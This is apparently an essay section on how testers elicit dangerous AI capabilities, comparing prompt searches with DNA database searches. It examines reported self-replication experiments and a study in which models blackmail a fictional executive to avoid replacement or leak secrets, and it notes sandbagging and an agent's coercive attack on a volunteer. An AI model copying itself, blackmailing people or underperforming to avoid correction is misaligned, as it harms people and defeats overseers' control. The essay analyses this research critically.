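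Critics also say that elicitation can supply the ability being tested, as when an expert's prompt already contains the difficult step. Testers can check for this by giving the same prompt to a much weaker system, or by giving the expert's notes to a novice who has no AI system. If either does about as well as the original system, most of the ability came from the expert.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, is harder to judge because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping test versions that rarely refuse requests, perhaps with extra training in the abilities of concern, because even attackers with few resources can often remove refusals. Such versions are a fair test of a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download, since attackers can retrain it themselves. They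 provide weaker evidence about a model that people can use only through the developer's website.

A third complaint is that testers report their successes and leave out their failures. This is a good objection to the report but not to the search. Two teams could make the same 4,000 runs and find the same best prompt. If one team publishes all 4,000 results and the other publishes only the 20 from that prompt, only the second team was fishing.

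### How much a hit weighs

Kaur's comparison of success rates on dangerous and safe systems also shows how strong the evidence from a whole search is. If *q*₁ is the chance that the procedure produces a hit on a dangerous system, and *q*₀ is the chance that it produces one on a safe system, then a hit multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by *q*₁/*q*₀. A failure multiplies them by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

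| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | A hit multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

If a system was as likely to be dangerous as not, a hit from the first procedure raises the probability of danger from 50% to 90%. A hit from the second raises it to about 51%, and even five hits in five independent searches would multiply the odds by only 1.33. The third procedure succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, so its results don't change the probability at all. Readers who are given only the success rate against dangerous systems, 90%, cannot tell these procedures apart.

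In the invented dispute, a hit means that at least one of the 200 prompts succeeds in at least 5 of its 20 runs. Then *q*₁ is about 74% for a system with one prompt with a true success rate of 25%, and *q*₀ is about 40% for a system whose prompts all have a true rate of 5%, so the testers' hit has a weight of about 1.8.

If the testers had known which prompt was strong and run only that one, the two chances would have been 59% and 0.26%, and the weight about 230. The other 199 prompts raise *q*₁ a little and *q*₀ a lot. But the testers could only find out which prompt was strong by searching.

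Retesting the best prompt from the search recovers the lost weight. Suppose a hit now requires that prompt to succeed in at least 28 of 200 fresh runs. *q*₁ drops to about 57%, because the search sometimes picks the wrong prompt, but *q*₀ drops to about one in a million, so the weight is more than 500,000.

### Estimating the two rates

To estimate *q*₁, testers run the procedure on positive controls. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Even with a good control, the measured *q*₁ will be too high if the system in question hides its ability when it detects a test and the control does not. A failure to find anything will then look more reassuring than it should.

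To estimate *q*₀, testers must repeat the whole search on acceptable systems, with the same number of prompts and the same freedom to change them. Running only the final prompt would not be enough, because the testers tuned it to the accused system. To show with 95% confidence that *q*₀ is below 10%, they would need 29 independent searches without a hit, or 116,000 runs in total.

It is also hard to decide which acceptable systems to use. All three systems in this table meet the 10% limit, but their *q*₀ values are very different.

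| True success rate of every prompt | Chance that a prompt gets 5 or more in 20 | Chance that the best prompt gets 28 or more in 200 fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | less than one in a trillion |
| 5% | 40% | about one in a million |
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 4.3% |

Without a retest, a search cannot distinguish a dangerous system from the one in the last row, which would produce a hit even more often than a dangerous system with one strong prompt. After a retest, the hit would have a weight of about 13 even against that system. The relevant comparison for *q*₀ is a capable system just below the limit, because an old, weak model gives a misleadingly low value, but testers may disagree about whether the capable system is acceptable. Where testers cannot estimate *q*₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which gives the lowest weight the evidence could have.

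In the Fable 5 case, every weaker model that Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those models were acceptable, *q*₀ for that output was close to 1, and the output was almost no evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous than they were. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, though, so it would be useful for an outside team to repeat the comparison.

How much weight a hit needs depends on the decision it is used to justify. Kaur calculates this from the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. If releasing a dangerous system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, a developer should release a system only when the odds of danger are 1 to 100 or lower. Suppose the odds before testing were 1 to 200. A hit with a weight of 9 raises them to about 1 to 22. That justifies a delay, but the system is still about 96% likely to be acceptable, so the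 hit is far too weak to justify announcing that the system has crossed a threshold.

### The dispute over DNA databases

Since the 1990s, forensic scientists have had a similar argument about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence when it comes from a database search. Police who find DNA at a crime scene may already have a suspect to test. If not, they can compare the DNA with every profile in a database and investigate whoever matches.

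The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, thought that searching a DNA database for a match was fishing. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, quote the council's 1992 report, which warned that an investigator with a database "fishes through the databank, trying out many hypotheses". The council recommended using a match only as grounds for a second test, on other parts of the DNA, and telling the jury only the second result. A fresh retest of a prompt follows the same logic.

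The council's second report, in 1996, noted that a small sample may not leave enough DNA markers for a separate test, and recommended a correction instead. The National Academies' *Statistical Issues*, a chapter of that report, explains the reason with coins. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is about one in a million, so that result would suggest that the coins are biased. But a person who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually see 20 heads from fair coins. The chapter therefore multiplies the probability of a chance match by the number of profiles searched, as in a Bonferroni correction. If one person in a million has the profile and police search 1,000 profiles, the corrected probability is one in 1,000.

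The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly rejected this reasoning in 1996, and Donnelly and Friedman later developed the case against it. An innocent person has one chance in a million of matching, however many other people the police test. Ruling out those people slightly strengthens the case against the person who matched, because somebody left the DNA and fewer candidates remain. Most statisticians who favour Bayesian methods agree, according to *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021).

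Donnelly and Friedman's formula for the weight of a single match, in its simplest form, is

*R* × (1 + *D*/*N*)

*R* is one divided by the probability of a chance match, *D* is the number of other people in the database, and *N* is the number of possible culprits outside it. The weight never falls below *R*, and it grows as the database covers more of the possible culprits.

The two sides are much closer than they seem. Suppose the database has 1,000 people, 100,000 others could have committed the crime, and everyone is equally likely to be guilty before the search. One person in the database matches.

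| | National Research Council | Donnelly and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| What the match is evidence for | The culprit is someone in the database | The culprit is the person who matched |
| Odds before the search | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100,999 |
| Weight of the match | 1,000 | About 1,010,000 |
| Odds after the search | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Both calculations end at odds of 10 to 1. The council's weight is smaller, but it applies to a claim that was far more probable beforehand. Donnelly and Friedman call the council's calculation "the right answer to the wrong question", because the jury has to decide whether one particular person is guilty. *Forensic identification* (2012) likewise says much of the confusion arises because each way of stating the claim has its own weight.

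Jurors will underrate the evidence against the defendant if they hear only "one in 1,000." If they hear only "one in a million," they may overrate it unless someone explains that the police had no reason to suspect the defendant before the search.

The council's correction also gives absurd results when the database is large. If the database included every possible culprit, a single match would be conclusive, yet the correction would reduce the weight of that match more than it would for any smaller database. The council accepted that a search of the whole population would be conclusive, but Donnelly and Friedman point out that the council gave no method for adjusting the correction in such cases.

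*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) concludes that each side is right in some settings. It multiplies the number of people searched by the chance that an innocent person matches. Modern DNA tests are so precise that the result is usually far below 1, and the size of the search hardly matters. In mass surveillance that flags people for a combination of common traits, the result can be far above 1, in which case most of the people flagged will be innocent. *Advances and Challenges in Forensic Genetics* describes a proposal by Laurent and colleagues to set the evidence required for a match according to the size of the database and the accepted risk of a false match.

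### Applying the dispute to prompts

The same multiplication works for a prompt search. If testers run 200 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 5%, the result for a prompt that succeeds 5 times is 0.52, so the size of the search matters a lot. For a prompt that succeeds 12 times, the result is about four in a billion, and the evidence would still be strong if the testers had tried thousands more prompts.

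Balding and Donnelly's reasoning also holds for a single prompt. Five successes in 20 runs are about 90 times as likely from a prompt with a true rate of 25% as from one with a true rate of 5%. The other 199 prompts do not change that ratio, but they affect the prior probability that this prompt is strong.

Suppose the testers started with a 50% chance that exactly one of their 200 prompts was strong and a 50% chance that none was. The starting odds that this prompt was the strong one, rather than that none was, were then 1 to 200. Multiplying by 90 raises them to 0.45 to 1, so it is still about twice as likely that no prompt is strong as that this one is. A tester who had a good reason to expect this prompt to work, and wrote that reason down before the search, could start from better odds.

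The comparison with DNA is limited because somebody must have left the sample, whereas it is possible that none of the prompts works. If police could rule out everyone else, the remaining person must have left it. But proving that the other 199 prompts were useless would not show that the last one was effective.

### Searching one system or screening many

Each additional prompt tried on a system gives the testers another chance to accuse it wrongly, which raises *q*₀ and makes a hit weaker evidence. If the testers instead run the same search on many systems and accuse the one that produces a hit, each additional system leaves *q*₀ unchanged for the others but increases the number of wrong accusations.

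Suppose a regulator runs the 200-prompt search on 20 systems, and every prompt on every system has a true rate of 5%. About eight systems will produce a hit. The weight of the evidence against each of them is still about 1.8, the same as if the regulator had tested only that system. But without a retest, eight developers could face false accusations.

Screening can also improve the evidence, because results from other systems help estimate *q*₀. If eight comparable systems produce hits and nobody thinks they are dangerous, the procedure produces hits too easily. If only one of 20 produces a hit, that hit is more striking. Donnelly and Friedman mention a similar effect for DNA, where finding many people who don't match suggests that the profile is rare, but they consider it negligible because scientists already know roughly how common each profile is. Testers of AI systems usually know far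 less about *q*₀, so a regulator that publishes only the system with the hit withholds some of the most useful evidence.

A hit may also affect the evidence that testers collect afterwards. Donnelly and Friedman warn that a DNA match can make later evidence, such as a victim's identification of the suspect, less trustworthy. Similarly, an expert who knows that a system has already produced one dangerous output may judge the next one more severely. Testers can guard against this by mixing in outputs from other systems and hiding which system produced each one.

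### Matching the search to the user

A search can produce strong evidence and still not fit the rule it is used for. A rule about ordinary users calls for a different effort from a rule about states or criminal groups. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider how much the relevant attackers would realistically invest, which techniques they could use and what alternatives they have. A test plan can turn these considerations into a search budget, as in the following example.

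| Part of the budget | Ordinary user | Well-funded criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | A few evenings of typing | Thousands of automated runs |
| Skill | No special training, but free to use published tips | Specialists in the subject and in prompting |
| Money | A normal subscription | Enough for paid staff, computing and custom scaffolds |
| Access | The product as sold, with its safeguards on | Possibly downloaded or stolen weights, retrained to remove refusals |

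Testers can rarely match every row. A small team cannot make as many attempts as millions of users, so it may use experts instead, hoping they will find in a week what the public would find in months. That is reasonable when the rule covers prompts that spread online. But if the experts use knowledge that ordinary users lack and cannot copy from a published prompt, their success may be weak evidence of what ordinary users could do. Similarly, a success on a version without safeguards can show what the model is able to do, but not that an ordinary customer could get it to do the same.

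The developer in the invented dispute could fairly ask who wrote the 200 prompts and how. If volunteers wrote them over a few evenings with a normal subscription, the search fits the rule. If specialists wrote them with access to the model's weights, the testers would need to show that an ordinary user could have found or copied the winning prompt. The number of prompts is less of a problem, since a persistent user could try 200 and a group could easily try more.

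Testers should set the budget before they search and then report how much of it they used before the first success. This can alert readers to a danger they would miss if they saw only a success rate. At the 5% success rate the developer itself reports, a user who picked a prompt at random from the testers' list for each attempt would need 20 attempts on average to get one success, and would have an even chance of succeeding within 14. The system might comply with a rule that limits the success rate to 10% and still give a patient user the forbidden result in an afternoon.

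One team's time to its first success is a single measurement. To find out how hard the task is for ordinary users, testers could recruit ten of them, give each one eight hours, and keep them from sharing prompts. If six succeed, the estimated chance of success within eight hours is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 26% to 88%. The testers should also publish the four unsuccessful searches, because an average time for the six successes alone would make the task look easier than it was.

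### What official documents require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains some of the most detailed official requirements for elicitation. Companies sign the code voluntarily. The European Commission says developers of the most advanced models can use the code's safety chapter to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. Companies must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix lists possible methods, including more computing time per task, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Companies must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and scaffolds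 that its legitimate users are likely to have.

These requirements set a minimum effort but no maximum, so a developer can't cite the code to show that an outside team searched too hard. But nothing in the appendix makes a success obtained with extraordinary effort proof that a model has crossed a threshold.

The code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods, with enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs. Test teams need enough engineers to find software bugs and refusals that make an ability look weaker than it is. Appendix 3 doesn't specifically tell them to look for faults that make an ability look stronger, although its general requirement for valid and reproducible tests should cover such faults. The appendix also doesn't specify a number of attempts or a method of correcting for a large search.

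Elsewhere, the code tells companies to leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests may have missed. This in effect treats a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, which suits decisions about releasing a model better than decisions about recalling one.

OpenAI takes a similar approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world. When it published the framework, OpenAI said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had, as in its first announcement about Astra in August 2026.

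According to the same document, some of OpenAI's automated tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily crossed it. The company then considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes an overall judgment. If a model underperforms on purpose, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored.

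### Criticism of developers' tests

Developers' elicitation has sometimes fallen well short of these standards. In 2025, one critic of their safety reports collected several examples. In one, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. Better elicitation apparently raised the score far more than the new version of the model did.

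The critic also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks, although real users can often try again and keep the best result. Google DeepMind's score on one such test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a 10% success rate can probably be improved a great deal.

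Critics also complained that companies did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on several biology tests, but the company did not say what result would have convinced it that the model was dangerous.

There are several replies to these criticisms. Anthropic had said that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so the gap may exaggerate the difference in elicitation. Neither DeepMind score is wrong; they measure different things, and which one to use depends on whether a user could recognise a good result among several attempts. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes faults that anyone could fix, such as a poor prompt, from limits that only some attackers could overcome in some situations, and from real gaps in a model's ability. Testers who assume that attackers will overcome every limit may exaggerate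 the danger. A company that treats a threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule that out depends less on perfect elicitation, provided it is honest about what it cannot rule out.

The critic acknowledged picking the examples because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis. Without a count of the cases where elicitation was adequate, the examples show that poor elicitation happened at leading companies but not how common it was.

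The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight developers' reports with the EU code more systematically. By then, Anthropic reported results from five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI from 12 attempts on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity. Allowing more attempts helps address the complaint about single attempts, but the scores are hard to compare. If one success is enough, a model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts would score 23% with five attempts, 46% with 12 and 92% with 50.

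OpenAI also said that it had used specially trained versions of its model where relevant, but the Institute found that it did not say for which tests. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for the other five developers, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. They may have used some without reporting them, so a reader cannot tell whether a low score from one of these companies reflects a weak model or a weak search.

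## Two published claims examined: self-replication and blackmail

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several leading companies would blackmail a fictional executive to avoid replacement. Both teams observed real behaviour after trying to elicit it. The missing details of how they did so matter little to the Fudan team's central claim but a great deal to the conclusions many people drew from Anthropic's report.

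### The Fudan self-replication claim

Many statements on AI safety treat self-replication as a red line, because a system that can copy itself could be hard to switch off. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The team put each model in a scaffold, told it to replicate itself on the machine it was using, and left it alone. A trial succeeded if it produced a second running system that worked like the first and did not depend on it. The team ran ten trials per model and restored the machine to its starting state after each.

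| Model | Successful trials | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |

With only ten trials, both success rates are very uncertain. The results do not show that Qwen was better at the task, since two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that Qwen did better because it looked for feedback more actively, but the difference may be due to chance.

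The results are much better evidence that these systems could copy themselves at all. A system could not plausibly succeed by luck at a task that sometimes took more than 30 steps. The researchers also seem to have checked the copies with some care. In at least one failed trial, Llama started a dummy program and treated it as the copy's language model. A cruder check might have counted that trial as a success.

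Whether this crossed a red line depends on the wording of the line. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a web page about the research, quotes a statement by leading AI scientists that no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The systems had no human assistance during the trials, but the researchers had told them to replicate, which is close to approval. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the systems can replicate, but provides almost no evidence that they tend to do so unprompted. Neither model refused in any trial, which shows a lack of safeguards against the request.

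Pan and colleagues mention a stricter definition, under which a system must first earn money and use it to obtain computing power, but they leave that test to future work.

### What the Fudan paper records about the search

The paper includes a complete log of one successful trial. Its main text mentions earlier experiments on two connected machines, at least one of them successful, but does not give the number of trials. It lists no abandoned scaffolds or instructions. It also describes successes in two more threatening scenarios without giving the number of attempts.

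The team has described its scaffold in different ways. The 2024 paper calls it a slight improvement on those OpenAI and Google used, with more forward planning and a more detailed format for the model's reasoning. A later paper by the same group calls it "generic" and not specially designed for dangerous abilities. But Fudan University's web page calls it "optimized" to elicit as much of the model's ability as possible. These descriptions can all be true, since a team can optimise a general-purpose scaffold. Still, optimising usually means trying several versions, and readers do not know how many the team tried.

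Reporting only the best of several scaffolds could inflate the success rates. Suppose Qwen's true rate was 70%, and the team tried five equally good scaffolds, ran ten trials with each, and reported the best result. The chance that at least one scaffold would reach 9 or more successes is about 55%. If Llama's true rate was only 30%, the same search would have about a 56% chance of producing at least one result of 5 or more. Selection of this kind could therefore make both published rates 20 percentage points too high.

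An unrecorded search is much less of a problem for the existence claim. If each scaffold worked only 10% of the time, a team that ran ten trials per scaffold would see 9 or more successes with about one scaffold in 110 million. Even then, the successes would be real. If the rule is about ability, the search was also a fair way to test the models, because people who download them can build whatever scaffold they like.

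Pan and colleagues also used their result to question OpenAI's and Google's low estimates of the risk. They argue that if weaker models can replicate, the companies probably failed to bring out what their own models could do. They may be right, but their tests and the companies' tests used different models, scaffolds and tasks. The team could not test the companies' models the same way because the weights were not public. Also running Llama and Qwen in an older scaffold would have shown how much the new one contributed.

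### Later tests of self-replication

A larger study by the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), tested 32 models, again with ten trials each. This time the system had to gain access to a separate target environment and start its copy there. Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The highest reported success rates were 70%, and a model small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in 30% of its trials.

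The figure of 11 in 32 is a best-of-10 score, meaning that it counts models that succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 5% success rate per try has a 60% chance of failing all ten, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate after ten failures is 0% to 31%. Some of the 21 models that never succeeded may therefore have the ability. Their failures still show that the scaffold could not do the task by itself. Success also correlated with general ability (0.69 with scores on a public benchmark), as one would expect if the models contributed most of the skill.

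The comparison between large and small models is less reliable. The researchers allowed two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for the others, mainly because larger models take longer to transfer. Some small models might have done better with more time.

Other groups have measured different things under the name "self-replication". UK AISI built RepliBench, which tests the component skills of replication, not the whole process. UK AISI argues that a system that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but that doing all of them would not prove that it can. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark with several levels of difficulty, counts copying a local file as self-replication at its lowest level. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research set a much harder task, in which a system first had to break into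 another machine on a test network.

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | A working copy on the same machine | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | A working copy in a separate environment | 11 of 32 models, at least once in ten trials |
| UK AISI, 2025 | Simplified component tasks | Best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025 |
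| *SOCK*, 2025 | Copying tasks of varying difficulty | 26 of 40 pairings of a model with a task |
| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026 | A working copy on a machine the system had broken into | Up to 81% of attempts |

The results in this table cannot form a single trend, because each row has its own task and scoring rule. The 81% in the last row is for Claude Opus 4.6, which copied the weights of an open Qwen model instead of its own, so this result is not quite self-replication. Two Qwen models that copied their own weights succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts.

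The Palisade result is still a large advance on the Fudan one, because the systems had to get past some security first. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of the abilities needed for loss of control, and that models showing them usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Palisade's results, published three months later, weaken that assessment for laboratory networks, although a real escape would also require a system to avoid detection and keep its copies running. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models did worst on these later stages and judged the models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

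There is less evidence about whether systems tend to replicate without being told to. Palisade's paper reports that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. The Fudan group's 2025 paper describes cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases show that the behaviour is possible in a scenario designed to elicit it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measures the tendency more directly, by giving more than 20 systems realistic work and counting how often they make more copies of themselves than they should. It concludes that a system's success rate at replication is a poor predictor of this risk.

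In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to, covered it fully and had results that would generalise. Three members of the team scored each study independently. The team rated the Fudan group's 2025 paper as "weakly plausible" evidence for autonomous replication and the RepliBench paper as "weakly implausible" evidence against it. Because the two papers conflicted, the team called the overall evidence "speculative". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. But the two papers conflict only if they address the same claim, and a system can copy itself in a cooperative laboratory yet fail to get past the identity checks and security it would meet outside. The review omits Palisade's test because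 the team's search for studies ended in August 2025.

### The blackmail study

Anthropic gave 16 models the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the system prompt also gave the model the goal of promoting American interests, which conflicted with the company's new direction. The researchers ran this version 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models in the test, classified the transcripts with some help from fixed text-matching rules.

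Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs (exact 95% confidence interval, 90% to 99%). Anthropic also ran a version in which the model was threatened with replacement but had no conflict over goals. In a separate corporate espionage scenario, the model could leak secret documents to a competitor. It had a conflict over goals there but faced no threat. The table shows the results for seven of the models.

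| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Espionage, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

Each percentage is fairly precise for its own prompt, but a model's rate can differ greatly from one prompt to the next. GPT-4.1 went from 80% to about zero when the researchers removed the conflict over goals. Qwen3 rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in three quarters of its runs. In an estimate of how prone a model is to harm its employer in general, all 100 runs of a scenario form a single cluster.

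Anthropic also ran control versions of both scenarios, without a threat or a conflict over goals. No model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. These results show that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour. They also suggest that the judge rarely mistook ordinary emails for blackmail, although emails written in response to a threat or conflict may be harder to classify.

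### What the search explains

*Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, as saying that the team got these results "after iterating hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". Lynch described the method in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* If a model decided to email the chief executive, for example, the team added a line saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They closed off such options until the harmful one looked like the best way for the model to reach its goal. Anthropic's own report describes the same approach, with emails implying that employees had already failed to change the executive's mind and that his likely successors agreed with him.

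In 2026 David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, criticized the study on television. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had to change the prompt "over 200 times" to get a headline. He also said that blackmail was "the only logical result" of the set-up and that the model was following a form of instruction, not scheming.

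Sacks's figure fits Lynch's "hundreds", but a lucky result among many prompts cannot explain the 96% rate. Suppose the team had tried 200 prompts, each with a true blackmail rate of 80%, and run each one 100 times. The chance that any of them would produce blackmail in at least 96 runs is less than 1 in 1,000. The winner's curse, the inflation that comes from selecting the highest score, is tiny here because the measured rate is very high and comes from 100 runs.

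The search also biases the result because the team kept changing the situation until Claude misbehaved, which makes the final prompt an extreme case by design. The 96% rate is a sound estimate for that prompt and supports a best-prompt claim. It does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail someone across the situations it encounters at work, and running the same prompt more times would not correct that.

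The search also affects comparisons between models. Anthropic developed the scenarios on Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, changing the prompts to make these two models more likely to misbehave. The other 14 models received prompts that nobody had adjusted for them.

| Models | Number | Average blackmail rate in the main version |
|---|---|---|
| The two Claude models used to develop the prompts | 2 | 92% |
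| Other Claude models | 5 | 58% |
| Models from other companies | 9 | 58% |

The tuning may partly explain the gap between 92% and 58%, but the two tuned models might have had high rates anyway, and two models are too few to tell. Tuning was not necessary for a high rate, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Claude Opus 4 without it.

The results for other companies' models are closer to a fresh retest. The researchers had not chosen the prompt based on those models' responses, and six of the nine blackmailed the executive in at least 67% of runs. Lynch said he was shocked, and Anthropic wrote that it would not necessarily have expected the prompts to work so well on other models. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the behaviour is not specific to Claude. But the retest used only one prompt, so it does not show that the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

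A retest can easily turn back into a search, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. The model did not blackmail anyone with the original prompt, but its rate rose to 12% after the researchers made a small addition. The 12% is fair evidence that Llama can blackmail, but comparing it with the untuned rates would be unfair because the other models did not get a second attempt.

Anthropic did not search for scenarios in which other companies' models misbehave but Claude does not, so a low rate such as Qwen3's 9% is weak evidence of safety.

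### Whether the models were following instructions

Sacks was right that the set-up pushed models towards blackmail, but he overstated his case. GPT-4o received the same prompt and blackmailed the executive in only 15% of runs, so other responses were possible. Lynch adds that a model could always accept its replacement. Blackmail was the most effective option only for a model that put its assigned goal, or its own survival, ahead of avoiding harm.

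Nobody had instructed the models to blackmail anyone. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. This simple instruction helped a lot, but a system that only followed instructions should have stopped altogether.

A more serious objection is that the models may have been completing a story. Anthropic concedes that the prompt put many important facts side by side and may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after Chekhov's advice that a gun on stage should eventually go off. A secret affair in a short set of emails looks like something the reader is supposed to use. Uuk and colleagues similarly note that the forced choice may have tested problem-solving more than a drive for self-preservation, and that the models sometimes justified their actions by the company's interests.

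Models may also behave better when they recognise an artificial test than they would in real use. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was in a test, so the artificial setting could have lowered the rate. But the researchers did not control which answer the model gave, and details that made a run seem real might also have encouraged blackmail. Anthropic adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions.

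Sacks also said that, a year later, nobody had seen this behaviour outside a test. Anthropic had likewise found no real cases when it published the study. The research team has since pointed to a related incident, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its changes to a software project. The agent appeared to be trying to pressure the volunteer into reversing the decision. This was coercion, though the agent had no secret to exploit. One incident can't establish how often such behaviour occurs, but it makes the scenario harder to dismiss as fiction.

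### The AISI critique and the replies

The most detailed criticism of such research came from scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The early ape results looked spectacular, but the psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and language that attributes human motives to models. They say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously.

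How far this applies to the blackmail study depends on the version. The finding first attracted attention in May 2025, when Anthropic described it in a safety report on Claude 4. The June study added rates for 16 models and a control condition, which answers much of the complaint about anecdotes and controls. The prompting was also deliberate and public, unlike the accidental cues in the ape experiments. The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because the study could not establish whether the models valued their survival, reasoned badly or distrusted the set-up, though Anthropic suspected a mixture of the three.

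Several researchers replied to the critique in interviews with Transformer. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, said the criticisms applied more selectively than a quick reading of the AISI paper suggested. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, objected to being grouped with weaker work, and the AISI paper had indeed praised the controls in one of his studies. Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the blackmail study, wrote that Anthropic had always made clear that the result came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. That defence fits the lower standard of evidence he applies to red-teaming.

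Anthropic's report states these limits clearly, but many news stories left them out. Lynch told Transformer that the team had wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. A long search does not weaken that kind of demonstration, but readers are mistaken if they treat the 96% reported with it as a measure of how models usually behave.

José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, wants researchers to go further and find out how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends long searches as a way to show which abilities exist and which framings bring them out, but suggests also measuring how long people need to elicit the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could have provided some of this information by publishing the blackmail rate for each of their hundreds of prompts.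 Readers should worry more if the rate climbed to 50% after five small changes than if it stayed near zero until the two-hundredth.

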